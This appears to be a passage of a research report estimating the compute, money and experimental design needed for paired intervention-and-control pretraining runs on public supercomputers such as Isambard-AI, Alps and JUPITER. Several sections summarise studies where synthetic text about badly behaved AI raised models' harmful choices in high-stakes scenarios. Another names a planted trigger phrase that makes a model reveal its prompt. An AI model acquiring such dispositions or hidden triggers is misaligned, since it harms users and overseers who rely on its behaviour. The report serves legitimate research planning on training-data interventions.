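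| Alps (GH200 part) | 10,752 | 10.6 × 10^18 | 94 million | 0.7 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| JUPITER | about 24,000 | 23.7 × 10^18 | 210 million | 1.6 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^26 |

The GPU count for JUPITER is rounded. Lockwood gives 5,884 nodes, or 23,536 GPUs, which would lower JUPITER's figure in the table by 2 percent. Nodes out of service would lower each system's figure by several percent.

At the all-in rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 100 days on Isambard-AI, about 50 days on Alps, and a little over three weeks on JUPITER. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy Isambard-AI for two years and nine months (half of its expected service life), Alps for a year and five months, and JUPITER for seven and a half months. A pair of runs would take twice as long, so a pair at 10^26 FLOP each would occupy even JUPITER for fifteen months.

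No operator will hand over a whole national machine for that long. Alps shows how much a favoured project can get in practice. Coles and colleagues describe how CSCS uses software to divide the system into separate platforms for climate and weather models, traditional simulation and machine learning, and how staff can move nodes between them. During the Apertus runs, the machine learning cluster had about 1,500 nodes, or 6,000 GPUs. The largest run used 4,096 GPUs, which was 38 percent of the GH200s in Alps. The larger model used 6 to 9 million GPU-hours in total, only 6 to 9 percent of what Alps could supply in a full year, even though it was the largest job the machine had ever run.

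### Can JUPITER train a large model in a week?

According to the Helmholtz Association's *JUPITER is Europe's fastest supercomputer*, the Jülich machine can train the largest language models in less than a week at full capacity. The estimate in cloudmagazin is more specific, at about a week for a model with 100 billion parameters. Andreas Herten, who leads a research group on accelerator chips at Jülich, calls this estimate highly simplified and says it depends on the model's design, the amount of training data and the number format.

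The amount of data matters most. In a week, 24,000 GPUs supply 4.0 million GPU-hours, which at the running rate come to 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. With 100 billion parameters, the formula gives:

**4.5 × 10^24 ÷ (6 × 10^11) ≈ 7.5 trillion tokens**

The specific version of the claim is true for a model trained on about 7.5 trillion tokens, or 5 trillion at the all-in rate. The larger figure is a substantial amount of text, but half of what Apertus used. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens, a run of 10^25 FLOP, would take between two and three and a half weeks.

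The Helmholtz version of the claim is wrong for any recent frontier model. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would occupy all of JUPITER for more than eight weeks even without failures. Pretraining on the scale estimated for Grok 4 would take about a year. The claim may be based on the advertised speed of 40 exaflops, which at perfect utilisation would yield 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in a week, slightly more than the usual estimate for GPT-4.

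### NAIRR is a collection of separate systems

The American programme uses chips of different types and ages at different sites, so it has no single machine to measure. The chips are supplied by its partners, which NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* puts at 13 federal agencies and 28 private-sector contributors.

In 2024 CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, added up the computing in the original pilot and got 3.77 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, using figures without sparsity where it had them. That equals about 3,800 of the GPUs in Isambard-AI. CSET's own comparison was about 5,000 H100s, which seems to assume a slower version of the chip. The pilot had granted AI projects about 3.3 million hours on these systems, a total that mixes GPU-hours and node-hours. CSET calculated that those hours would yield 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP at full utilisation.

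Even that total, which combines every project's time and assumes every chip runs at its peak, is about a third of the compute needed for one run at the lower target. At Apertus's 32 percent utilisation, it would be a tenth. CSET warned that no single project could get all of this compute.

The estimate is now mainly of historical interest because Summit, the Oak Ridge National Laboratory supercomputer that provided 87.5 percent of the capacity, was due to close in October 2024. The rest of the pilot's capacity came to less than half an exaflop.

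Newer systems have since filled part of the gap. A list from the NAIRR Pilot (2025) includes these machines with Hopper GPUs:

- Vista, in Texas, with 608
- DeltaAI, in Illinois, with 456
- Expanse AI, in San Diego, with 136
- Bridges-2, in Pittsburgh, and Anvil AI, at Purdue University, with 80 each

Vista, the largest, could supply 5.3 million GPU-hours a year. At the all-in rate, that is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so one run at the lower target would occupy all of Vista for two and a half years. All five machines together have 1,360 GPUs and could do about 9 × 10^24 FLOP a year, just short of one such run. They are also too far apart to be combined for ordinary pretraining.

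Total GPU-hours overstate the available compute when they include older chips. Including the earlier generations on the same list, NAIRR's partners have about 3,100 GPUs, or 27 million GPU-hours a year. That is more than half of Isambard-AI's supply, but most of those GPUs are much slower than a GH200. The 27 million figure is also an upper limit, because the machines serve other users.

Companies have also donated computing time. Voltage Park promised one million H100 hours, which would yield about 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP at the all-in rate. That is ample for hundreds of small projects but only 8 percent of one lower-target run. Donations can also stop. A 2026 NAIRR Pilot presentation lists the contributions from Nvidia's DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as on pause.

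### Horizon and the machines of the next few years

The American position changed in 2026 with Horizon, an NSF-funded machine at the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC). In July, TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026) reported that Horizon's GPU racks were working, with 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper. Horizon opened to early users in November, according to TACC's *Horizon User Guide*.

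A Blackwell GPU of this kind has a dense 16-bit peak of roughly 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about two and a half times that of a GH200. Horizon therefore has a peak of around 10^19 FLOP/s, nearly the same as Alps, though it has less than half as many GPUs. If a training run reached the same utilisation as Apertus, Horizon could do between 0.7 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, and one run at the lower target would take less than two months. Assuming equal utilisation is a little generous, because a faster chip loses more work for every second it waits, but a run of the same size also needs fewer chips, which reduces communication losses.

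That makes a lower-target pair physically possible on an American academic machine for the first time since Summit, though not through NAIRR. Dan Stanzione, TACC's director, says in Bruch's account of the new NAIRR Operations Center that the facility around Horizon will provide the computing NAIRR users need. But in *Horizon*, TACC also promises the machine to physics, climate science, medicine and energy research, so NAIRR projects can expect only a part of it. The Operations Center's $35 million over five years pays for a common portal, user support and coordination, not for another machine.

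Horizon will grow in a second phase, but perhaps not in a way that helps training. Besides the Blackwell systems, UT Austin's *UT Eclipses 5000 GPUs to Increase Dominance in Open Source AI* (2025) mentions servers with Nvidia's Vera CPUs, which would add little training compute. Jülich also plans to extend JUPITER, but insideHPC describes the extension as a module for running trained models. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues expect Isambard-AI to serve for five or six years, so its GH200s should still be in use in 2028, when companies will have moved on to much faster chips.

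### What 8-bit training adds in practice

Chips that can do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast do not necessarily double the figures in the table of yearly capacity. When the Apertus team switched the main matrix multiplications to 8-bit numbers after about 8 trillion tokens of training its 8-billion-parameter model, throughput rose 26 percent, from 6,960 to 8,790 tokens per second per GPU.

The gain is well below twofold because the format speeds up only part of the work. Attention (the step that relates the tokens of a passage to one another), data exchange between GPUs and parameter updates took as long as before. If 8-bit arithmetic doubled the speed of only about 42 percent of the run, the gain would be 26 percent.

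The switch also harmed the model. Loss rose immediately by about 0.01, stayed stable, then climbed much further after about 300 billion tokens. The team went back to an earlier checkpoint and finished the run in 16-bit. Some of its members later trained more stably in 8-bit by reordering operations inside the model, so a team that plans for 8-bit from the start may avoid the problem.

Training in 8-bit precision can be worth the risk. A 26 percent speed-up shortens the steady part of a run by about a fifth, while discarding 300 billion tokens loses less than 2 percent of a 17-trillion-token run. If the gain held at full scale, Isambard-AI's yearly capacity at the all-in rate would rise from 3.6 to about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. But the evidence comes from one trial on a small model, and the damage appeared only after hundreds of billions of tokens. A team applying for a fixed number of GPU-hours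 would be wise to budget at the 16-bit rates and treat any gain from 8-bit training as a reserve.

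## Designing the intervention run and its control arm

A team can arrange an intervention run and its control in several ways, and the one that uses the least compute needs a tenth as much as the one that uses the most. The pairs that researchers have already run, all far below 10^25 FLOP, show which questions each saving in compute rules out.

### Pairs that researchers have already run

Tice and colleagues trained versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differed in what their training text contained about AI. Each version trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining text. For some versions, the team added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the text, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and acts either well or badly.

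The team tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with one acceptable and one harmful action. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios, and the other 1,503 were new to every model. The table gives the share of harmful choices.

| Change to the training text | Covered scenarios | New scenarios | Covered scenarios, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 45% | 40% | 35% |
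| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Well-behaved AI added in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% |
| Badly behaved AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Badly behaved AI added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% |

The two kinds of synthetic document act as controls for each other. They have the same form and describe the same situations, so extra text about AI dilemmas can't by itself explain the fall from 45 to 9 percent. A control without synthetic documents could not have ruled out that explanation.

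Before post-training, adding the good examples only in midtraining worked slightly better than adding them throughout, with a tenth as many synthetic tokens. After post-training, the midtraining-only approach kept only half the benefit, 11 points of the 22-point reduction. It kept about four-fifths when the test prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. A late change may therefore capture most of the effect or only half of it, depending on when and how researchers measure it.

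The bad examples are a stronger warning. Added throughout, they left the post-trained model with fewer harmful choices than the control. Added late, they left it with more. A team that had tried only the cheap late version would have drawn the opposite conclusion about the full-length one. (Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may explain part of this.)

The team, which used 256 GH200s, thanks the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing for access to Isambard, so a British public machine has already hosted intervention runs of this kind. One run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or a little over three days, including post-training. The paper's main table lists these as H100 hours, but a GH200 contains a GPU of the same generation.

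For the control, Tice and colleagues took the unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues had pretrained for *Deep Ignorance* on 128 H100s and redid only its midtraining. This saved most of a run, but it meant that the main pretraining for the control and the intervention models took place on different machines. The versions with synthetic documents throughout also had their data in a different order from the control.

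O'Brien and colleagues faced two design problems that would recur at any scale. First, their stronger filter removed about 8 percent of the pretraining documents, which would have shortened the filtered model's training run. They trained it twice on some of the remaining text so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. Second, the unfiltered control had to learn the subject, since a filter can't remove knowledge that the control never acquires. They trained the control until it answered half of a set of four-choice biology questions correctly, compared with a quarter by guessing, and spent the rest of their budget on filtered models.

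Wei and colleagues built the Hubble models with an American NAIRR grant of time on Nvidia's DGX Cloud. Their runs together took 200,000 GPU-hours on 64 A100s, an older chip. The core of the project is eight models that cover every combination of two sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two training lengths (100 and 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the text (standard, or with passages inserted). Comparing the four matched pairs let the researchers separate the effect of the insertions from the effects of model size and run length.

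They matched the two versions of the training data more carefully than Tice and colleagues could. They deleted from both versions any document that already contained one of the passages, then inserted the passages between existing documents so that the rest of the text stayed in nearly the same order. They also withheld a random selection of the passages, which serve as a control within the altered model, so many questions about memorisation need no second run. Questions about a model's general behaviour do need one, because a single model can't both have and lack a disposition.

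By the usual formula, a run by Tice and colleagues takes 6 × (6.9 × 10^9 parameters) × (5.5 × 10^11 tokens), or 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The lower target is about 440 times as large. Few teams would have the compute to train four or eight models at that size, so the choice of design matters more.

### What each design costs

Let C be the cost of one full run, and f the fraction of the run in which the two arms differ. For a change confined to midtraining, f is about 0.1.

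Two full runs cost 2C. If the arms share everything up to a certain point, the team pays once for the shared part and twice for the ending:

**(1 − f)C + 2fC = (1 + f)C**

If another team has already trained the shared part and published a checkpoint, only the two endings still need training, which takes 2fC of compute. Comparing one new run with another team's finished model takes C.

| Design | Cost | FLOP if C = 10^25 and f = 0.1 | Questions it suits | Questions it cannot answer |
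|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two full runs | 2C | 2.0 × 10^25 | Any change to data or method, including removal of a topic | At what stage the change had its effect |
| One run that splits near the end | (1 + f)C | 1.1 × 10^25 | Additions to late training text | How a model behaves if it has never met a topic |
| Two branches from an existing checkpoint | 2fC | 0.2 × 10^25 | Late additions to a model that others designed | As above, and anything the other team's choices rule out |
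| New run against a published control | C | 1.0 × 10^25 | Large effects of a change made from the start | Small effects, unless the match is very close |

A late split uses less compute than two full runs, and both branches start from the same parameters, so accidents in the first 90 percent of training affect them equally. The remaining noise can be small. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) finished a 1.6-billion-parameter model three times from the 90 percent point, each time on a different sample of the same kind of text. The average score over ten benchmarks varied by only about 0.1 points, though single benchmarks moved by more than a point.

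Late splits also use less compute per change as the number of changes grows. Testing k changes against one control takes (k + 1)C with full runs but (1 + kf)C with a late split. At f = 0.1, ten late changes and their control take 2C, the same as a single full pair. A team might use late splits to screen many ideas and keep full runs for the best ones. The results with badly behaved AI show that this plan is risky, because a change can have one effect when applied in the last tenth of training and another when applied throughout.

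A team that intends to branch should plan for it from the start. Many runs, including those of O'Brien and colleagues, gradually lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) from near the beginning, on a schedule set by the run's total length. The Apertus run instead kept the rate constant and reduced it only at the end, so a new final phase can start from any checkpoint saved while the rate was constant.

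Researchers can also combine designs. Tice and colleagues redid only the midtraining of an inherited control, so their first comparison required (1 + f)C of computation. The control and its three full-length variants took about 3.1 runs' worth of computation instead of four.

### Whether Apertus could serve as a ready control

Apertus 70B is the obvious candidate for a published control near the lower target. Its training run was about two-thirds the size of that target. *Apertus* gives the settings in detail, and the team has released the training code, the scripts that rebuild the training text, and many checkpoints from the run. A team that trusted it as a control would not need to do a full training run for the control arm.

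A published run can be a good control if its developers have released enough to replay it, and there is a precedent at small scale. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained OLMo-2-1B, a fully open model with about 1.5 billion parameters, changing 1.8 percent of the text and keeping everything else in the original order. The new run's training loss rose and fell with the original's at almost every step. On 10,000 benchmark questions unrelated to the changes, the original model scored 55.5 percent and the new one 55.2 percent.

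Replaying Apertus would be harder, for several reasons:

- The team published scripts for rebuilding the training text, and the underlying collections may have changed since. The *Apertus* model card tells people who want personal or copyrighted material removed to contact the owners of the datasets. A few missing documents wouldn't matter for a large intervention, but they could for one that alters 0.016 percent of the tokens, as in Hubble.
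- The mixture of text changed in five stages, and the new run would have to change it at the same points.
- After 4.4 trillion tokens the team doubled both the batch size, from 8.4 to 16.8 million tokens, and the number of nodes.
- At one point the loss came out as an invalid number, probably because of a hardware fault, and the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and replayed the text from there.
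- The text already contains planted material for research on memorisation and data poisoning. The new run needs the same material in the same places.
- Hardware and software will have changed since 2025.

Most mismatches between the new run and Apertus can be avoided with care, but other features of Apertus would limit the questions the comparison could answer even if the match were perfect. Its training method left 2 percent of tokens out of the loss calculation to keep the model from memorising passages, so Apertus is a poor control for a study of memorisation. A new run also has to copy the 2025 recipe, including its weaknesses. A team that wanted the best model that can now be trained with 10^25 FLOP would need to train its own control.

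Before the full run, a team could check whether its setup matches the Apertus run by completing the first one or two percent of training with no intervention and comparing its loss curve with the public Apertus curve. If the curves disagree, the team needs its own control arm and has used little compute to find out. The Apertus team made a related comparison with OLMo 2. It ran OLMo 2's data pipeline, saved the resulting tokens, and trained its own design on exactly the same sequences for 20,000 steps.

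As a second check, the team could take the published checkpoint from just before the final stage, complete the last tenth of the run on its own machine, and see whether the resulting model is similar to the published one. This would add fC, bringing the total to (1 + f)C, little more than half of what a full pair would require.

The same point in the run suits the design that needs the least compute, two branches from an existing checkpoint. The Apertus team lowered the learning rate and switched to its best text at 13.5 trillion of 15 trillion tokens, which makes f exactly 0.1. Two branches would take 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Resuming a run properly requires both the parameters and the state of the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into adjustments. This state includes running averages of past adjustments. The Apertus optimiser averages over an unusually long history, so restarting it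 from nothing could disturb the model more than usual. The model card mentions only checkpoints, so a team would have to ask CSCS or the universities whether they kept the full training state.

Loss normally falls faster once the learning rate starts to drop in the last stage of training, as it did in the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the rate of decline hardly changed. The team suspects that the larger model's learning rate had been too low throughout training. If so, the model may also respond weakly to new text in the last stage, and a late intervention could look less effective than it would in a better-tuned run.

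I would therefore treat

 Apertus as a usable control for large effects of changes made from the start, and as a doubtful one for anything subtle.

### Chance differences between runs

Two runs with identical text and settings still produce different models, because a number called the seed randomizes the parameters' starting values and the order of the text. The difference between an intervention run and its control therefore includes both the effect of the change and chance variation, and a single pair of runs can't separate them.

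In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured how much benchmark scores vary by chance. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each, and the models differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. That difference must exceed about 1.96 times its standard deviation, or 2.8σ, to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

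| Benchmark | Number of questions | σ between seeds, in points | Difference a single pair must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 1.11 | 3.1 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 2.15 | 6.0 |

Tests with many questions are much steadier. Madaan and colleagues also recommend scoring the probability that a model gives to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. On ARC-Challenge, this raises the ratio of the average score to σ from 46 to 382. That increase overstates the improvement, because a model that guesses already gives the correct answer a probability of 0.25. Measured from the guessing level, the improvement is only about 1.6-fold.

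No such table exists for the misalignment scenarios of Tice and colleagues. Their error bars show variation between eight wordings of the prompt, not between training runs, and they acknowledge that they lacked the resources to repeat the runs. But the same arithmetic gives a rough idea of which results are unlikely to be due to chance. Chance could plausibly produce the fall from 45 to 9 percent only if σ were at least about 13 points. A σ of 5 points would be enough to produce the fall to 31 percent in the filtered model, and a σ of 2 points would be enough to produce the rise to 51 percent.

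Measures of behaviour may well be noisier than measures of knowledge. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared copies of BERT, an early and much smaller language model, on a measure of gender bias. The average was 0.45, with a spread of 0.11 between pretraining seeds, and two seeds differed significantly. If misalignment rates varied by the same proportion, σ would be 11 points. The main result of Tice and colleagues would still be detectable with that much noise, but the effect of filtering would not.

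Some seeds also produce outlier runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers fifty runs, ten at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden jumps in loss and finished as outliers. A team that used one of those two as its control arm would wrongly credit its intervention with an improvement. Even the normal runs agreed only moderately on individual questions, so claims about how a model answers a single question need more caution than claims about its average accuracy.

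The direct remedy is to repeat the pair. Averaging over n pairs shrinks the part of the difference due to chance by a factor of √n, so halving it takes four pairs and 8C of compute. Nobody will do that at 10^25 FLOP. Repeats are practical at small scale, because a model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the tokens, needs a hundredth of the compute. Ten such pairs would take 0.2C, a tenth of the compute for the full pair, and each run would still be larger than any in the studies of repeated training above.

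Small repeats give σ for every planned test, so the team can drop the noisy ones before the expensive runs begin. They also show whether the effect keeps its direction, which varied in two studies of a short first stage of training on artificial data. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) used models of 154 million parameters, and the stage often helped in some of three repeats and hurt in others. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used models of 3 billion parameters. The effect kept its direction across three seeds in every category of practical task, but changed sign on a grammar test and a test of verbatim recall.

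Repeated runs of small models may overestimate the noise in large ones, which would make them a cautious guide. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that models trained with different seeds come to predict similar text early in training and then drift apart. Larger models grow alike again later, but the smallest never do. Larger models aren't steadier in every respect, though, since the outliers in *PolyPythias* appeared only at the largest size.

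A team can also measure some of the noise directly in the full-size model by finishing one arm three times from the 90 percent point, with the last tenth of the text in a different order each time. The two extra endings use 0.2C and capture only the noise from late training. Together with the ten small pairs, they raise the budget for a full pair from 2C to 2.4C.

### Several experiments in one run

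A run this expensive should be used to answer more than one question. Bordt and Pawelczyk put ten experiments into the single run described above. Among other things, they planted facts about invented people and things, answers to benchmark questions, strings for testing memorisation, and a trigger phrase that makes the model reveal its prompt. Together, the ten experiments altered 3.7 billion of 210 billion tokens. Five repeated earlier studies that had each used separate runs, and all five reproduced the earlier findings.

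The method works only if the experiments are independent, meaning that the result of each would be the same without the others. Bordt and Pawelczyk devised a test for this that a team can run beforehand. They take a checkpoint from partway through an existing run and train it briefly on text that includes about 1 percent of material from one experiment, then measure the outcomes of all ten experiments. Repeating this for each experiment gives a ten-by-ten grid, in which any large number off the diagonal means that one experiment affects another. They found no such numbers. To check that the test can detect interference, they applied it to ordinary benchmarks, and training on the answers to an easy science test raised scores on a harder one by 6.2 points.

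The test was unsuitable for one of the ten experiments, and a few steps of training can't reveal an interaction that builds up over trillions of tokens. Wei and colleagues used a check that takes more compute. They trained three extra 1-billion-parameter models, one with only the copyright material, one with only the privacy material and one with only the benchmark material. Each behaved like the model that had all three.

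Interference is likely when an experiment changes a large share of the text, or when two experiments aim at similar behaviour. Tice and colleagues found both conditions in one case. Removing discussion of AI, which affected 9 percent of pretraining documents, lowered harmful choices by 14 percentage points in a model without synthetic documents. In a model that also had the good synthetic examples, it lowered them by only 5 points, from 9 to 4 percent. A team that had made both changes in one run could not have said how much each contributed.

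A pair of runs at 10^25 FLOP could therefore test one large intervention, such as a filter, along with a number of small planted experiments on unrelated subjects. The planted material should go in the same places in both arms so that it doesn't create a second difference between them. Its controls are the items researchers leave out at random, as in Hubble. Apertus has already included material of this kind in training at 70 billion parameters, with no major instability.

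## The cost of a pair in GPU-hours, money and energy

A full pair at the lower target takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing that by the two rates from the Apertus run gives the computing time:

- At the running rate: 2 × 10^25 ÷ (1.12 × 10^18) ≈ 18 million GPU-hours
- At the all-in rate: 2 × 10^25 ÷ (0.76 × 10^18) ≈ 26 million GPU-hours

For a pair at the lower target, restarts and other overheads take 8 million GPU-hours, more than the main run of the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model took. A pair at the upper target needs ten times as many GPU-hours in total, about 180 to 260 million.

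### Machine time for each design

The table gives these hours as shares of a machine's yearly supply, for runs of 10^25 FLOP. In each cell, the lower figure uses the running rate and the higher uses the all-in rate. In designs where the two arms differ only near the end, they share the first 90 percent of training.

| Design | GPU-hours | Isambard-AI | Alps | JUPITER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two full runs | 18–26 million | 38–55% | 19–28% | 9–13% |
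| One run that splits near the end | 10–14 million | 21–30% | 10–15% | 5–7% |
| New run against a published control | 9–13 million | 19–28% | 9–14% | 4–6% |
| Two branches from an existing checkpoint | 1.8–2.6 million | 4–6% | 2–3% | about 1% |

Two branches from the Apertus checkpoint itself would need a little less than the bottom row, because that run was smaller than 10^25 FLOP.

At the upper target, two full runs would occupy the whole of Isambard-AI for roughly 4 to 5.5 years, Alps for 2 to 3 years, or JUPITER for 10 to 15 months. If the two runs split late, the time on JUPITER would fall to 6 to 8 months. The two cheapest designs would need a published run from another team, about fifteen times the size of the Apertus run.

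### Renting the same hours

The easiest price to find is the commercial one. Few companies rent out GH200s, but many rent out the similar H100. On 28 November 2026 an H100 cost $2.95 an hour, 2.1 percent more than a week earlier, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Reserved chips cost money even when idle, so the all-in hours apply:

**26.3 million GPU-hours × $2.95 ≈ $78 million**

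Other measures give different prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of actual deals at specialised GPU clouds, which stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, with a median advertised rate of $3.53. That month, the consultancy IntuitionLabs found that Amazon Web Services listed prices of $6.88 on demand and $5.97 for capacity booked and paid for in advance. At the on-demand price, the pair would cost $181 million.

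The only GH200 price available is lower. In September, GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* listed the chip from $2.29 an hour, which would cut the pair's cost to $60 million. But the site shows the cheapest offer for each chip, including an H100 at 16 cents an hour, and nobody gets a whole cluster at such prices.

The team would need about 6,000 GPUs on one fast network for six months. Even small numbers of GPUs were hard to find from February to April 2026, when SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s as sold out. If customers who sign for three months or longer pay a quarter of the price in advance, as the same page assumes, the team would owe nearly $20 million upfront.

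Prices have also changed direction. The SemiAnalysis index for the H100 fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to about $2.80 in summer 2025. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contracts then rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A team that had budgeted for the pair at the October price would have been $17 million short by March.

Rental prices kept rising for most of 2026, while the prices AI companies charge their customers fell (Phillips, 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*). In late November, however, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus of chips. A project starting in 2027 could therefore pay noticeably more or less than $2.95.

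Newer chips would not currently save money. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation, rented for $9.52 an hour in late November, 3.2 times the price of an H100. If it trains about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the pair would cost around $100 million on B200s.

### What an hour costs a public owner

Isambard-AI cost £225 million. Its 5,448 GPUs supply 239 million GPU-hours over five years, so the purchase price works out to £0.94 per GPU-hour. The University of Bristol values the GH200 modules at around £25,000 each, which would make them about 60 percent of the total cost.

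Power and staff are additional costs. The site's 5-megawatt limit allows at most 44 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity a year. At an assumed 25 pence per kilowatt-hour, that would cost £11 million, or £0.23 per GPU-hour. The true price may be higher because the university pays a premium for renewable power. The Bristol centre has about 35 staff. If each costs £80,000 a year, they add £0.06 per GPU-hour, bringing the total to about £1.23.

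JUPITER's budget is a useful check because it includes running costs. Of its €500 million in core funding, €273 million pays for hardware, software and services, and €227 million for power, cooling and operating staff. Over five years of full use, running costs come to €0.22 per GPU-hour, not far from the £0.29 estimated for Isambard-AI. The purchase adds only €0.26, bringing the total to €0.48, well under half of Isambard-AI's, mostly because of the lower purchase cost. JUPITER's whole equipment contract works out at less than €12,000 per GPU, which suggests either that JUPITER got a very large discount for the size of its order or that the two budgets cover different things.

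| Price basis | Per GPU-hour | Pair at 10^25 FLOP per run | Pair at 10^26 FLOP per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon on-demand list price, October 2026 | $6.88 | $181 million | $1.8 billion |
| H100 market price, November 2026 | $2.95 | $78 million | $780 million |
| One-year H100 contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $62 million | $620 million |
| Isambard-AI, purchase only | £0.94 | £25 million | £250 million |
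| Isambard-AI with power and staff | about £1.23 | £32 million | £320 million |
| JUPITER with power and staff | about €0.48 | €13 million | €130 million |

The Isambard-AI figures for the larger pair are hypothetical, since it would need more GPU-hours than the machine can supply in five years.

Even Isambard-AI's full cost is only a little more than half the market rental price, if a pound is worth $1.30. A cloud company has to cover interest, profit and idle chips, and in a shortage it can charge whatever the highest bidder will pay. None of this applies to a government that bought its chips two or three years ago. The calculation for public machines also understates their cost, because it assumes that every GPU is in use every hour for five years. With 92.5 percent of nodes in service, the cost per GPU-hour rises from £1.23 to £1.33.

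### The work that a pair would displace

A ministry that gave a pair time on an existing machine would spend almost no extra money, because it has already bought the chips and they would use about as much electricity on other jobs. It would, however, give up the research that those hours would otherwise have supported.

The pair would give a single answer about one large model, and that answer has to be worth more than the other work the same computing time could support. On Isambard-AI, 26 million GPU-hours would cover about 19 awards of the largest size offered in an open call, 2,600 entry-level awards, or 1,300 training runs like those of Tice and colleagues. On JUPITER, the pair would take 1.75 times the computing time offered in the 2025 AI competition.

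Nobody has put a price on the displaced work, but commercial rental prices give a rough ceiling for some of it. If the displaced researchers could do the same work on a commercial cloud, a government could make up their loss for about $78 million. Some researchers could not move their work. For example, one team on Isambard-AI uses sensitive NHS blood-test data to study the early stages of Alzheimer's disease, and an official quoted by the University of Bristol argues that patients would not want that data handled anywhere less secure.

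The loss also grows faster than the number of hours. If reviewers rank proposals well, the first million hours taken from other users displace only the weakest projects, and later hours displace increasingly strong ones. A pair that takes an eighth of JUPITER's year would therefore do much less harm than one that takes half of Isambard-AI's, even though both use the same number of GPU-hours.

### What a bare run leaves out

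A project also uses computing time for pilot runs, false starts, data preparation, post-training and evaluation, and this extra use can be large. CSCS allocated 9 million GPU-hours to Apertus 1.5, while Xu and colleagues count about 2 million in the logged production runs. Of those 2 million, the larger model's main stages took 1.5 million and the smaller model's took 225,000. The rest went into training both models to handle longer texts.

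The log leaves out post-training, evaluation, some training phases, idle time on reserved chips, and ablations (test runs that change one factor at a time). The reservation grew from about 150 to 600 nodes and also served related projects.

If the 7 million GPU-hours that were allocated but not logged are added to the estimate for a pair as a fixed amount, the total is 33 million. Multiplying the estimate by 4.5, the ratio of allocated to logged hours, would give 118 million, or two and a half years of Isambard-AI, which is almost certainly too much. The team was building a product, with image and audio input and several rounds of post-training, and much of the work outside the main runs would have taken about as many hours even if those runs had been ten times longer.

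A budget built up item by item comes out close to that:

| Item | Assumption | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Two full runs | all-in rate | 26.3 million |
| Ten small pilot pairs | each run 1/100 of a full run | 2.6 million |
| Two extra endings for one arm, to measure noise | each a tenth of a run | 2.6 million |
| Post-training of both arms | a tenth of each run | 2.6 million |
| One failed start | 5 percent of a run | 0.7 million |
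| Data preparation and evaluation | rough allowance | 1 million |
| **Total** | | **about 36 million** |

Post-training is the least certain item in the estimate. Training on a small set of example conversations would need far less than a tenth of a run's compute, while a serious attempt to train both models as agents could need more than a tenth. The team has to budget for post-training twice, because post-training only one model would spoil the comparison.

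Data preparation is cheaper than it may seem. If an 8-billion-parameter model read all 17 trillion tokens to decide which documents to remove, the factor in the formula would be 2 instead of 6, because the model doesn't learn:

**2 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP**

That is about 360,000 GPU-hours at the all-in rate, and a smaller filter would need a fraction of that. Delay can be a bigger problem. While Xu and colleagues were collecting images from the web, their repeated requests to suspicious addresses led internet providers to block an address shared with other Alps users, and the team had to stop until it had built a better filter.

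Apertus 1.5 had a core team of 23 people. At an assumed £100,000 each, salaries for a team of that size would come to £2.3 million a year, less than a tenth of what the GPU-hours for the two runs cost Isambard-AI's owner.

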